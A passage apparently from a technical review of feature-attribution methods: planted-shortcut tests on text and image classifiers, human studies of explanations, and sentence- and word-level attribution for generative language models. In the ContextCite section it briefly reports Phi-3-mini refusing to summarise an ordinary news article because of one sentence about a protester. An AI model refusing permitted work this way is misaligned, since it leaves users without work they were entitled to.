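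Scores can also reliably answer narrower questions. They measure how much of the difference from a chosen baseline each feature accounts for, given a particular way of dividing that difference among the features. Scores computed with shuffled data can show that a feature is safe to discard. If the model's curvature has a known limit, a gradient can guarantee whether the output will rise or fall for input changes up to a certain size. Such limits are easier to establish for a shallow decision tree than for a large neural network, so the guarantees are weakest for the models where explanations are most needed.

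The best evidence so far on how often such problems occur concerns unstable rankings. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68 per cent), at least one pair of correlated features swapped places in the ranking in more than a tenth of the models. This happened in 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more. These figures do not mean that most rankings are mostly wrong, because a single unstable pair was enough for a dataset to count, and datasets with more features have many more pairs. In a separate test on Lending Club loans, three pairs of features were correlated but none was unstable, because the features in each pair differed in importance.

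That survey compared models with each other and did not check whether a model's scores predicted that model's own behaviour. To measure how often scores mislead in this sense, researchers would need to choose trained models and ordinary inputs without looking for failures, and write down their questions in advance. For a loan model, a question might be whether an extra £5,000 of income would lower the predicted risk. For a language model, it might be whether removing a given condition from the prompt would change the answer. The researchers would record the answer implied by each score, then run the model on the changed input to see what it actually does.

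The study should report the error rates for low scores and for wrong signs separately, since they lead to different mistakes. It would also have to compare the scores with plain gradients, with always giving the more common answer, and with direct queries that use the same amount of computing. If direct queries did as well, scores would have little value for predicting the effect of a particular change. They might still be worth computing for a prompt of several thousand words, where the investigator first has to decide which changes to try.

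## Do the methods find misreadings planted on purpose?

Judging whether an explanation correctly identifies a model's fault requires knowing what the fault is. For most trained models nobody knows, so experimenters create a fault. They put a shortcut into the training data, check that the model relies on it, and see whether an explanation method identifies it. The tests of Hide and Seek, Counterfactual Modality Attribution and the agent SAIA in earlier sections followed the same plan.

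Such tests are harder when a method must reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of than when it must confirm one the investigator already suspects. An explanation that shows the shortcut is still useless if the person looking at it doesn't notice anything wrong.

### Checking that the model uses the shortcut

Adding a cue to the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. If the model ignored the cue, a faithful explanation would ignore it too, and the experimenters would wrongly count that as a failure. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, guard against this with the following protocol for text classifiers:

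1. Choose a shortcut, such as a new token "#0" that always means a negative review and a token "#1" that always means a positive one.
2. Copy examples from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random positions and set the labels to match them. Add these copies to the original data, which makes the dataset 20 per cent larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and a second model of the same design on the original.
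4. Test both on new examples whose labels depend only on the shortcut.

The model with the shortcut should get almost everything right, and the model without it should do no better than chance. In the experiments, the models with the shortcut scored at least 99.7 per cent and the others scored 50 per cent. On the original test data, the shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average, so a developer who looked only at test accuracy would have had little reason to worry.

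Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use a similar check for images. They add the cue to pictures that lack it and that the model does not assign to the cue's class, then count how many switch to that class. They call a model faulty if more than 85 per cent switch, and sound if, for every cue and class they test, fewer than 10 per cent do. The test needs both kinds of model, because a method that highlights the cue in both has not detected the fault.

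### Finding a known shortcut in text

Bastings and colleagues applied their protocol to three English datasets: short film reviews, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They planted three types of shortcut:

- **One token:** a single token determines the label.
- **Token in context:** the token determines the label only if a second special token is also present.
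- **Ordered pair:** two tokens determine the label by the order in which they appear.

The two-token shortcuts imitate cues that classifiers pick up from real data. For example, classifiers trained on the long film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "7 / 10", in which neither number means much by itself, and largely ignore the rest of the text.

The researchers tested BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text in sequence. Each explanation method ranked an input's tokens by score. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting only the top token for a one-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The table gives the results for short reviews.

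| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

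The L2 norm combines the slopes for a token's embedding into a single score, the square root of the sum of their squares. It was by far the best method on BERT, although some researchers had considered it unsuitable because it is never negative and so can't show whether a word counted for or against the answer. Its precision was at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, and 0.87 in the worst. Averaging the same slopes gave a precision between 0.34 and 0.46.

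On the LSTM, the L2 norm found about half of the planted tokens in two-token shortcuts, and gradient times input did better. Gradient times input also found the one-token shortcut every time on the LSTM, but only 29 per cent of the time on BERT.

The precision of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For the one-token shortcut in long reviews, precision on BERT was 0.99 with a baseline of mask tokens, 0.59 with the all-zero embeddings that Sundararajan and colleagues used, and 0.28 with padding tokens, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. LIME was steadier, with a precision of at least 0.59 in every setting when it used 3,000 altered copies of each input.

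No ranking of methods carries over from one model to another. Even on the same LSTM, a perfect result on one-token shortcuts did not predict success on two-token ones. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has connections that bypass its layers, but they did not test this. Both models are far smaller than current language models, and each result comes from one training run. The L2 norm's success on BERT is therefore a weak reason to use it on a current model. A developer would do better to plant a shortcut of the suspected type in a copy of their own model and see which method finds it.

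Without such a test, a developer may have no way to choose between conflicting explanations. In one film review, the L2 norm gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. Someone who suspected that BERT was using the names of famous people could have found evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

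### Highlighting a cue that the model ignores

Adebayo and colleagues planted three cues in images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, and identified dog breeds. In the bone-age data, for example, they put the tag "MGH" on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

They compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, on which 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made four comparisons:

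- **Known cue:** the faulty model's heatmap of a tagged picture against an ideal one that highlights only the tag. High is good.
- **False alarm:** the sound model's heatmap of a tagged picture against the faulty model's. High is bad, because the sound model then looks faulty.
- **False match:** the sound model's heatmap of a tagged picture against the ideal one. High is bad for the same reason.
- **Unknown cue:** the two models' heatmaps of a picture *without* the tag. High is bad, because nothing in the faulty model's heatmap would then alert someone who had no tagged pictures.

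The table gives the results for the tag in the bone-age task. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network.

| Method | Known cue | False alarm | False match | Unknown cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
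| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag in the faulty model, but they also tended to highlight it in the sound one. The problem was worse for dog breeds, where the plain gradient matched the tag better in the sound model (0.76) than in the faulty one (0.71). A bright tag on such a heatmap would therefore have been almost no help in judging whether the model used it.

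Guided backpropagation scored best on the known cue and worst on the other three measures. This fits the 2018 "sanity checks" by Adebayo and others, described in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025), in which some methods produced similar heatmaps even after the researchers randomised the model's weights or shuffled the training labels. Methods that pass back only positive values are largely insensitive to the weights in a network's later layers. A heatmap that hardly depends on the weights will show a conspicuous tag whether or not the model learned to use it.

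The methods did badly on the blurred background even when the tester knew about it. Similarity to the ideal heatmap ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across all tasks and methods. However, an appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison in the bone-age task, so the size of this failure is uncertain.

#### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The strongest evidence on false alarms comes from *Feature salience*, in which Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same collection of photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to predict the answer. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. They then tested all the networks on pictures with and without the watermark.

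The first group of networks did rely on the watermark. Their AUROC (the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher dog score than a random cat) was 0.92 on pictures with the same bias as their training pictures, but fell to 0.79 when cats and dogs had the watermark equally often. Networks trained on the balanced version had an AUROC of 0.89 on both.

Five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, highlighted the watermark in all three groups of networks. Whether a picture had a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how strongly the heatmaps highlighted that area. Whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training explained at most 3 per cent. An edge-detection filter, which uses the picture but not the network, produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to what stands out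 in a picture.

Some of the highlighting may still be faithful. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark affected their output even though they had never learned to use it. The heatmaps also left out the sign of the scores, and including it might have separated the groups better. But neither point explains why the watermark was so prominent in the heatmaps for the balanced networks, whose accuracy it barely affected.

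Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings as Lapuschkin and colleagues, so this result makes a bright source tag on the horse classifier's heatmap weaker evidence of a shortcut than it once seemed. The cut-and-paste test is unaffected because it measured the classifier's response to the tag. Visual prominence also does not fully explain why the tag was highlighted, since the deep network's heatmaps of the horse photographs highlighted the horse and not the tag.

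### Testing concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that do not score the parts of an input. One is concept activation, which they tested using TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept chosen by the user. The user collects pictures that show the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate the model's internal activations for those pictures from its activations for others. The classifier's weights define a direction inside the model, and TCAV measures whether moving the activations in that direction would raise the score for the class.

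This worked for the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but failed for the blur. The user also has to think of the right concept. When Adebayo and colleagues supplied only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the bones of the forearm, the results for faulty and sound models were too similar to tell apart. Other concept methods can mislead. In the coloured-block test on celebrity faces in *Hide and Seek*, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary faces collapsed when every training picture had a block, yet a method called PCBM gave real facial features its highest scores in that case.

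Training-example ranking explains an output by listing the training examples that influenced it most. Adebayo and colleagues used a version that estimates how the model's error on a test picture would change if one training picture counted more in training. For a tagged X-ray, the faulty model's list contained many other tagged X-rays, as expected. The method also worked for the blur, which the heatmaps had missed. But the investigator has to start from a picture that contains the cue and then notice what the listed pictures have in common. A standard quality measure for these lists, the share of examples from the right class, went up for faulty models, so it could give false reassurance.

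### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

An investigator who doesn't know about a cue may have only ordinary pictures to examine. On such pictures, heatmaps from the faulty and sound bone-age models had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods. By the rule of thumb, these heatmaps were clearly different, yet Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps could not reliably reveal the fault. Their caution is reasonable, because heatmaps from two sound models with different random starting weights might differ just as much. The investigator also couldn't tell from a difference in the heatmaps that a hospital tag was the cause.

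Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these similarity figures are hard to interpret. In their tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, while an ideal heatmap scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the measure seems to depend heavily on how researchers calculate it.

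Cardozo and colleagues proposed a replacement that asks how much information an explanation contains about the fault:

1. Train 100 models with a planted shortcut and 100 without it.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the score.

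The models identified shapes in two sets of artificial images, one of flat shapes and one of three-dimensional scenes. The shortcuts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe and noise over the whole picture. A score of 0.5 is chance, meaning the classifier found no useful information.

| Images and shortcut | Heatmaps | Training examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
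| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3D scenes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3D scenes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3D scenes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every type of explanation contained some information about the shortcut. Most surprisingly, heatmaps for the 3D scenes revealed the faulty models at least 98 per cent of the time even when the pictures neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to the class it indicated, although people could see no obvious sign of a problem. Learning a shortcut apparently changes how a model handles unrelated pictures.

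This is good evidence against the claim that explanations contain no trace of an unknown shortcut, but it doesn't show how to find one. The classifier learned from 140 models whose faults the researchers already knew, and someone with a single suspicious model has no such examples. A more relevant test would be to train the classifier on models that rely on stripes and then see whether it recognises models that rely on squares. If that worked, one detector could screen for shortcuts its makers hadn't thought of.

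#### Comparing whole datasets

Looking at heatmaps one at a time may be a poor way to search for misreadings. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the unsuspected borders around aeroplanes only after sorting heatmaps for a whole class. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarised heatmaps by the kind of object or region they highlighted, and detected shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the pictures.

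Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, turned the comparison of heatmaps into a statistical test called OSCAR. It checks whether a model relies on features linked to an attribute such as a person's sex:

1. Take the model under audit and train two others. One learns the same task from data in which the attribute doesn't predict the answer, and the other learns to predict the attribute itself.
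2. Compute heatmaps for all three models on the same test pictures, and divide the pictures into regions.
3. Rank the regions by importance in each picture, and take each region's median rank over the whole test set.
4. Remove from the rankings of the audited model and the attribute model whatever the balanced model's ranking can predict. The correlation between the remainders is the result.

A high correlation means that the audited model focuses more than the task seems to require on the regions that help to predict sex. The balanced model also offers some protection against the false alarms that Clark and colleagues found, because a region that merely stands out should rank high in all three models and so largely cancel out.

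In one experiment, networks learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 pictures, 9,950 of which showed either blonde women or men with other hair colours. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the network and how the researchers divided the pictures. In similar experiments, it was 0.76 to 0.92 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. When the researchers raised the share of counterexamples, such as blond men, to 40 per cent of the training data, the correlation became negative for faces and fell towards zero for X-rays.

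The result followed the strength of the shortcut, which is better evidence than a single success. A simpler check tested whether sex could be predicted from the models' internal activations. This worked almost equally well for the biased and balanced hair classifiers, so it did not distinguish them. A model can contain information about someone's sex without using it for the task.

Achara and colleagues then reduced the influence of the regions that OSCAR had identified. For one hair classifier, this raised accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 21 to 75 per cent, while using randomly rearranged maps instead left it at 21 per cent on average. For X-rays, accuracy rose only from 26 to 30 per cent in one network and fell slightly in another.

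OSCAR can reveal an unsuspected place in the image but not an unsuspected attribute. The investigator must already have considered sex as a possible shortcut, have labels for it and be able to align the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that combining heatmaps across a dataset assumes that the shortcut contributes in the same place in every image, which need not be true. The paper's method still starts from known attributes.

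#### Looking in the training data

Heatmaps of a test picture can't show a cue that the picture lacks. Bacha and George demonstrate this with a classifier for sheep and cows. They put a red square in the corner of training pictures of sheep, but not in the test pictures. The classifier learned to rely on the square and often labelled sheep without it as cows. For one such mistake, a popular heatmap method called Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which would suggest that the classifier had used the right part of the picture but still mislabelled it.

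Their alternative, training feature attribution, makes heatmaps of the *training* pictures. It first finds the training pictures that most influenced the output, by checking whether learning from each one would push the model's weights in the same direction as learning from the test picture. It then uses gradients to find which of their pixels are responsible for that influence. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training picture showed a sheep with a red square, and the heatmap highlighted the square.

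The investigator did not need a test picture with the cue, which removes one of the obstacles that Adebayo and colleagues identified for training-example ranking. The method needs the training data as well as the weights, so few outside auditors could use it. A heatmap might also highlight a bright red square even if the classifier did not rely on it. Bacha and George partly answer this concern by varying how many training pictures had the square and showing that the square's score rose as the classifier came to depend on it more.

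They also checked the heatmaps on ordinary photographs. They kept only the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels in an influential training picture and trained the model on those pixels for one more step. The error on the test picture fell about twice as much as with a random tenth of the pixels. The heatmaps therefore contain information about what the model would learn, though the evidence that they reveal shortcuts comes from one simple cue.

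#### Searching for natural shortcuts

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, went further by looking for shortcuts that nobody had planted. Their system searches the training data of a text classifier and then tests the classifier itself:

1. A language model examines unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false.
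2. The program runs the code on labelled examples and keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the system counts the pattern as a shortcut.

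The main test used MNLI, a dataset in which a classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The system selected ten patterns, including negation and word overlap between the sentences. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, on six. Neither model relied on one particular pattern, even though it was among those most strongly associated with a label. A search of the training data alone would have reported that pattern as a shortcut, so the last step is essential.

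Two further results support the method. Retraining BERT to rely less on the patterns raised its accuracy by 12.6 points on a separate test designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the system to film reviews, it found words strongly associated with positive or negative labels but correctly reported no shortcuts, since such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect.

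These shortcuts may already have been suspected. Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had established which shortcuts they use, and that work may well have been in the training data of the language model that proposed the patterns. The system also can't find anything that is hard to write as a line of code, such as a writing style. Rewriting a sentence to remove one pattern can also change other things, so the measured effects may be too large. Still, the system combines a broad search with a test of the model's behaviour, which none of the heatmap methods does.

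### Do people notice?

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess a dog-breed classifier. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

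| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led the uninformed group to reject the faulty model conclusively. Among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, only TCAV brought the median rating of the faulty model below the midpoint. This makes sense because TCAV gives a score for "tag" by name, while someone viewing a heatmap has to decide whether a bright corner matters. Participants who knew about possible shortcuts but saw only predictions rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

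The explanations did have some effect on the uninformed group, whose median rating for the faulty model was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without any. The researchers mark this difference as statistically significant. With heatmaps and concept activation, the rating fell only for the faulty model. With training-example ranking, the sound model's rating was just as low, so those participants may only have become more cautious in general. An explanation that makes people hesitate over a faulty model has some value, even if they can't identify the fault.

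These results seem to conflict with the husky experiment, in which nearly all the students mentioned the snow or background after seeing LIME's explanations. But the snow was easy to see, and two misclassified pictures gave clues to it. Misclassified examples like these make a shortcut much easier to guess, but an investigator may not come across any.

Explanations can also make people worse at understanding a model. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments with a control that the husky study lacked. Some participants saw maps that highlighted whatever was visually prominent in a picture, regardless of the model. They predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately than people who saw no explanation. If Clark and colleagues are right that attribution heatmaps mostly follow visual prominence, some real heatmaps may do similar harm.

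### Blind trials on natural shortcuts

Planted shortcuts are a useful first test, but they are unusually easy to find. Experimenters tend to choose cues that are compact, conspicuous and almost perfectly predictive, such as a red square or a token that appears nowhere else. Natural shortcuts can be much harder to see, so a method that finds every planted one might still miss them. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray.

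A convincing trial would use models from ordinary training whose shortcuts had already been discovered, for instance when the models failed in a new hospital. The organisers would mix them with models that had passed the same checks, and keep the findings unpublished so that neither people nor language models could know the answers. They would randomly assign investigators to different explanation methods. A comparison group would get the same time and number of queries, but no explanations.

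Each investigator would have to name the suspected cue and propose a change to the input that should alter the output. The organisers would then test that change, because nobody has a complete list of a natural model's shortcuts and an apparent false alarm might be a real discovery. They would count the shortcuts each group found and the sound models it wrongly flagged. The comparison group is crucial because, if it did just as well with queries alone, investigators would do better to spend their time changing inputs than studying heatmaps.

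## Do the methods work on prompts and generated text?

Most of the tests in the last two sections used models that choose from a short list of labels. These models have one output to explain, and all of their input comes from outside. A language model that writes an answer produces an output for every token, so someone has to choose which ones to explain. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next. Prompts can run to thousands of words, so an error has far more possible causes than in a film review. With the strongest models, outsiders can usually only send queries, so they can't use gradients or tracing.

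Methods that remove whole sentences from a prompt have worked fairly well despite these changes, at least on small open-weight models. The evidence for methods that score single words is weaker, which is a problem because a misreading often depends on one word.

### Which output, and which inputs?

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that a score for generated text has no fixed meaning until someone states which question it answers. Nguyen calls this statement an attribution contract. It has five parts:

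- the quantity to explain, such as a token's logit or its probability
- whatever stays fixed during the calculation
- the output to explain, which may be one token or a whole passage
- the way the model generates text, since some models refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing from left to right
- the parts of the input that can receive credit

Integrated gradients can produce different attribution maps for the same model, prompt and answer, depending on which output is explained and which text can receive credit. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the map explains "noir" and all the earlier text can receive credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", because the words the model has just written help to predict the next one. If those words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". A third map explains the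 whole French sentence in terms of the prompt alone.

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading the first kind of map as if it were the second. For example, a summary might contain a false fact, and a map might attribute the false word mostly to earlier words in the summary and only slightly to the source document. An engineer might conclude that the model made up the fact without drawing on the document. But a map restricted to the document could point to a sentence that the model misread, which would call for a different repair.

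To measure how much credit generated words receive, Nguyen ran integrated gradients on 120 short factual questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. The model's own words received 29 per cent of the credit, the question 25 per cent, the system prompt 10 per cent, and the markers that structure the chat the rest. When Nguyen restricted credit to the prompt, on average only 56 per cent of its five highest-ranked tokens stayed the same. Even switching from a token's logit to the logarithm of its probability reordered the prompt tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between the two versions.

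Some of this disagreement may be numerical error. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and its selection can change abruptly along the route from the baseline to the real input, which gradients don't capture. Even with 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output was 47 per cent of that change. Holding the selection fixed reduced the gap to 17 per cent. The rankings still contained useful information, since deleting tokens in the order of their scores beat random orders for 91 per cent of the outputs tested. The main argument doesn't depend on these figures, because even accurate calculations can give different answers to different questions.

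Restricting credit to the prompt can also hide where a statement came from. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an answer that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age follows from the first sentence, so if that sentence stays fixed, the source passage that gave the birth year may get no credit for the age. Someone diagnosing a long answer should therefore start with the first statement that went wrong, because later errors may only repeat it.

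### Removing sentences from the context

ContextCite scores the sentences of a context, meaning the documents that a user or a search tool supplies along with a question. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make 32 or more copies of the prompt, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. For each copy, calculate the probability that the model would give to its *original* answer, or to one statement in it.
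4. Convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The weights are the scores.

This is close to LIME, except that copies similar to the original get no extra weight. Thirty-two copies can be enough because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, they were enough for a context of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer. The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

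Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and answers from two small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Removing the sentences it scored highest lowered the probability of the original statement at least as much as removing those chosen by attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning. Attention weights came close on Llama but did badly on Phi. ContextCite's scores also predicted the effects of random removals well. This is better evidence that scores predict behaviour than most methods offer, but it doesn't show how the model would respond if a sentence were reworded instead of removed.

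For diagnosis, the most useful feature of ContextCite's scores is that they are meant to identify the sentence that led to a statement, whether or not it supports the statement. A citation names a supporting sentence, and a false statement may have no support anywhere in the context. When Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake in New York, the top-scoring sentence mentioned a protester who had set himself on fire outside the United Nations building. That one sentence apparently led the model to refuse an ordinary request.

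Repetition can make a sentence look less important than it is. Suppose two emails in a thread both state a deadline, and the log-odds of the model's answer are 2 if either email is present and −2 if both are missing. Removing one email changes nothing, so scoring each email by deleting it gives both a score of zero. A linear fit over all four combinations does better, giving each a weight of 2, but it wrongly predicts that removing one email would matter. With five such emails, each weight falls to 0.25, and the penalty may reduce it to zero. An instruction that appears five times in a prompt could therefore look ignored even though the model is following it. Users can check for this problem by leaving a few random removals out of the fit and testing whether the formula predicts their results.

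Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the scores were less accurate for single words than for sentences. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. A linear formula would represent "not" poorly for the same reason as in the toy example, where the word has an effect only alongside "delete".

### When only the answer's text is available

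ContextCite never needs the model's weights, but it does need the probability of a given answer, which commercial services often don't provide. The alternative is to let the model write a new answer each time and measure how far its meaning has moved. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, do this for single words:

1. Make altered versions of the prompt by removing or replacing words, and collect the model's answer to each.
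2. Measure how far each answer has moved from the original one. The measure is the least total distance that the words of one text would have to travel, in a space where similar words lie close together, to become the words of the other.
3. Measure the distance d between each altered prompt and the original in the same way, and give the altered prompt a weight of exp(−(d/σ)²). The number σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
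4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the movement of the answers from which words changed. Its coefficients are the scores.

In the main test, Dehghani and colleagues made 64 versions of each of ten prompts and compared the scores with keywords they had marked as critical. The probability that a keyword scored higher than an unmarked word was 0.84 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B and 0.88 for Claude 2.1. This measures whether the scores look sensible, since nobody had established which words the models used. As a test of faithfulness, *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* also reports a correlation of 0.994 between the models' results on the main test and their published accuracy. But the correlation is based on three models, and a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have more faithful explanations.

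The scores were also unstable. After one token was added to the end of the prompt, the old and new sets of important words shared only 62% of their combined words for GPT-3.5, 45% for Llama and 44% for Claude. gSMILE is also a poor detector of underweighting because it discards altered prompts whose answers did not change by a statistically significant amount. An answer that stays the same after an important word is removed is the main evidence that a model ignored the word.

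Both methods have to run the model again for every new prompt. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, avoid this by training a separate program in advance. Their method, ESCI, dates from August 2026 and needs only text:

1. Collect 20,000 responses from the model under investigation, and convert the sentences of each prompt and response into lists of numbers.
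2. Train a small network to give a low number, called an energy, to a real prompt and response, and a higher one to mismatched pairs.
3. Train a second network to select prompt sentences for a given sentence of the response. The selected sentences should have a low energy with it and the rejected ones a high energy. A penalty keeps the selection short.
4. Apply the second network to new prompts without querying the original model again.

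To test the selections, Rezaee and colleagues had two open-weight models write short biographies from lists of facts. They then ran each model with only the selected facts, and again without them, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the new text supported the original sentence. The table gives the score with only the selected facts minus the score without them, so higher is better. The comparison uses a version of LIME that uses only text.

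| Who or what selected the facts | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The model that wrote the biography | 0.066 | 0.289 |

ESCI did only slightly worse than LIME on this measure. On a measure of sentence similarity, ESCI scored 0.023 for both models, while LIME scored about 0.30. Rezaee and colleagues attribute LIME's higher score to shared wording. They also say ESCI did better than the models' own ratings, a form of self-explanation, but in the table this is true only for Llama.

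ESCI's more basic weakness for diagnosis is that it learns which prompt sentences usually go with which responses and never changes the prompt it is explaining. If a model normally follows an instruction but ignores it once, ESCI may still select the instruction. It is probably better suited to monitoring thousands of routine answers than to investigating one strange failure.

| Method | What it needs | Unit | Runs of the model | Main reported result |
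|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Probability of the original answer | Sentence | 32 or more per answer | Matched or beat rival methods at finding influential sentences |
| gSMILE | Text | Word | 64 per prompt in the main test | 0.84 to 0.88 agreement with chosen keywords |
| LIME, text only | Text | Sentence | Up to 1,000 per prompt | 0.131 and 0.250 in the biography test |
| ESCI | Text | Sentence | 20,000 once, then none | 0.108 and 0.228 in the biography test |

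The results in the last column come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. ESCI needs fewer total calls to the model than LIME after 20 prompts, but fewer than ContextCite with 32 copies only after 625 answers. The investigator would also probably have to retrain ESCI whenever the provider replaced the model.

### Testing scores with natural edits

All of these tests remove text, which raises the earlier objection that a model may respond to the damage and not to the missing information. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, designed a test that keeps the text fluent. They trained a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a different label:

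1. Ask the model under investigation to classify a text, such as a film review.
2. Use an attribution method to rank the tokens by how strongly they favoured the chosen label over the runner-up, a form of contrastive attribution.
3. Replace the top 10 per cent of the tokens with gaps, and have the editor fill them to suit the runner-up.
4. If the model keeps its original label, raise the share to 20 per cent and so on, up to 50 per cent.

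A faithful method should identify the tokens that matter, so the label should change after fewer edits. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh compared two versions of Gemma-2b, a small open-weight model: one they had fine-tuned on the classification task, and the general instruction-following version, which they used without further training. The table shows the average percentage of tokens that one of the editors replaced in short film reviews. Texts whose label never changed count as 50%.

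| Attribution method | Fine-tuned | Off the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient (L1 norm) | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Removing one token at a time | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 43.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 |
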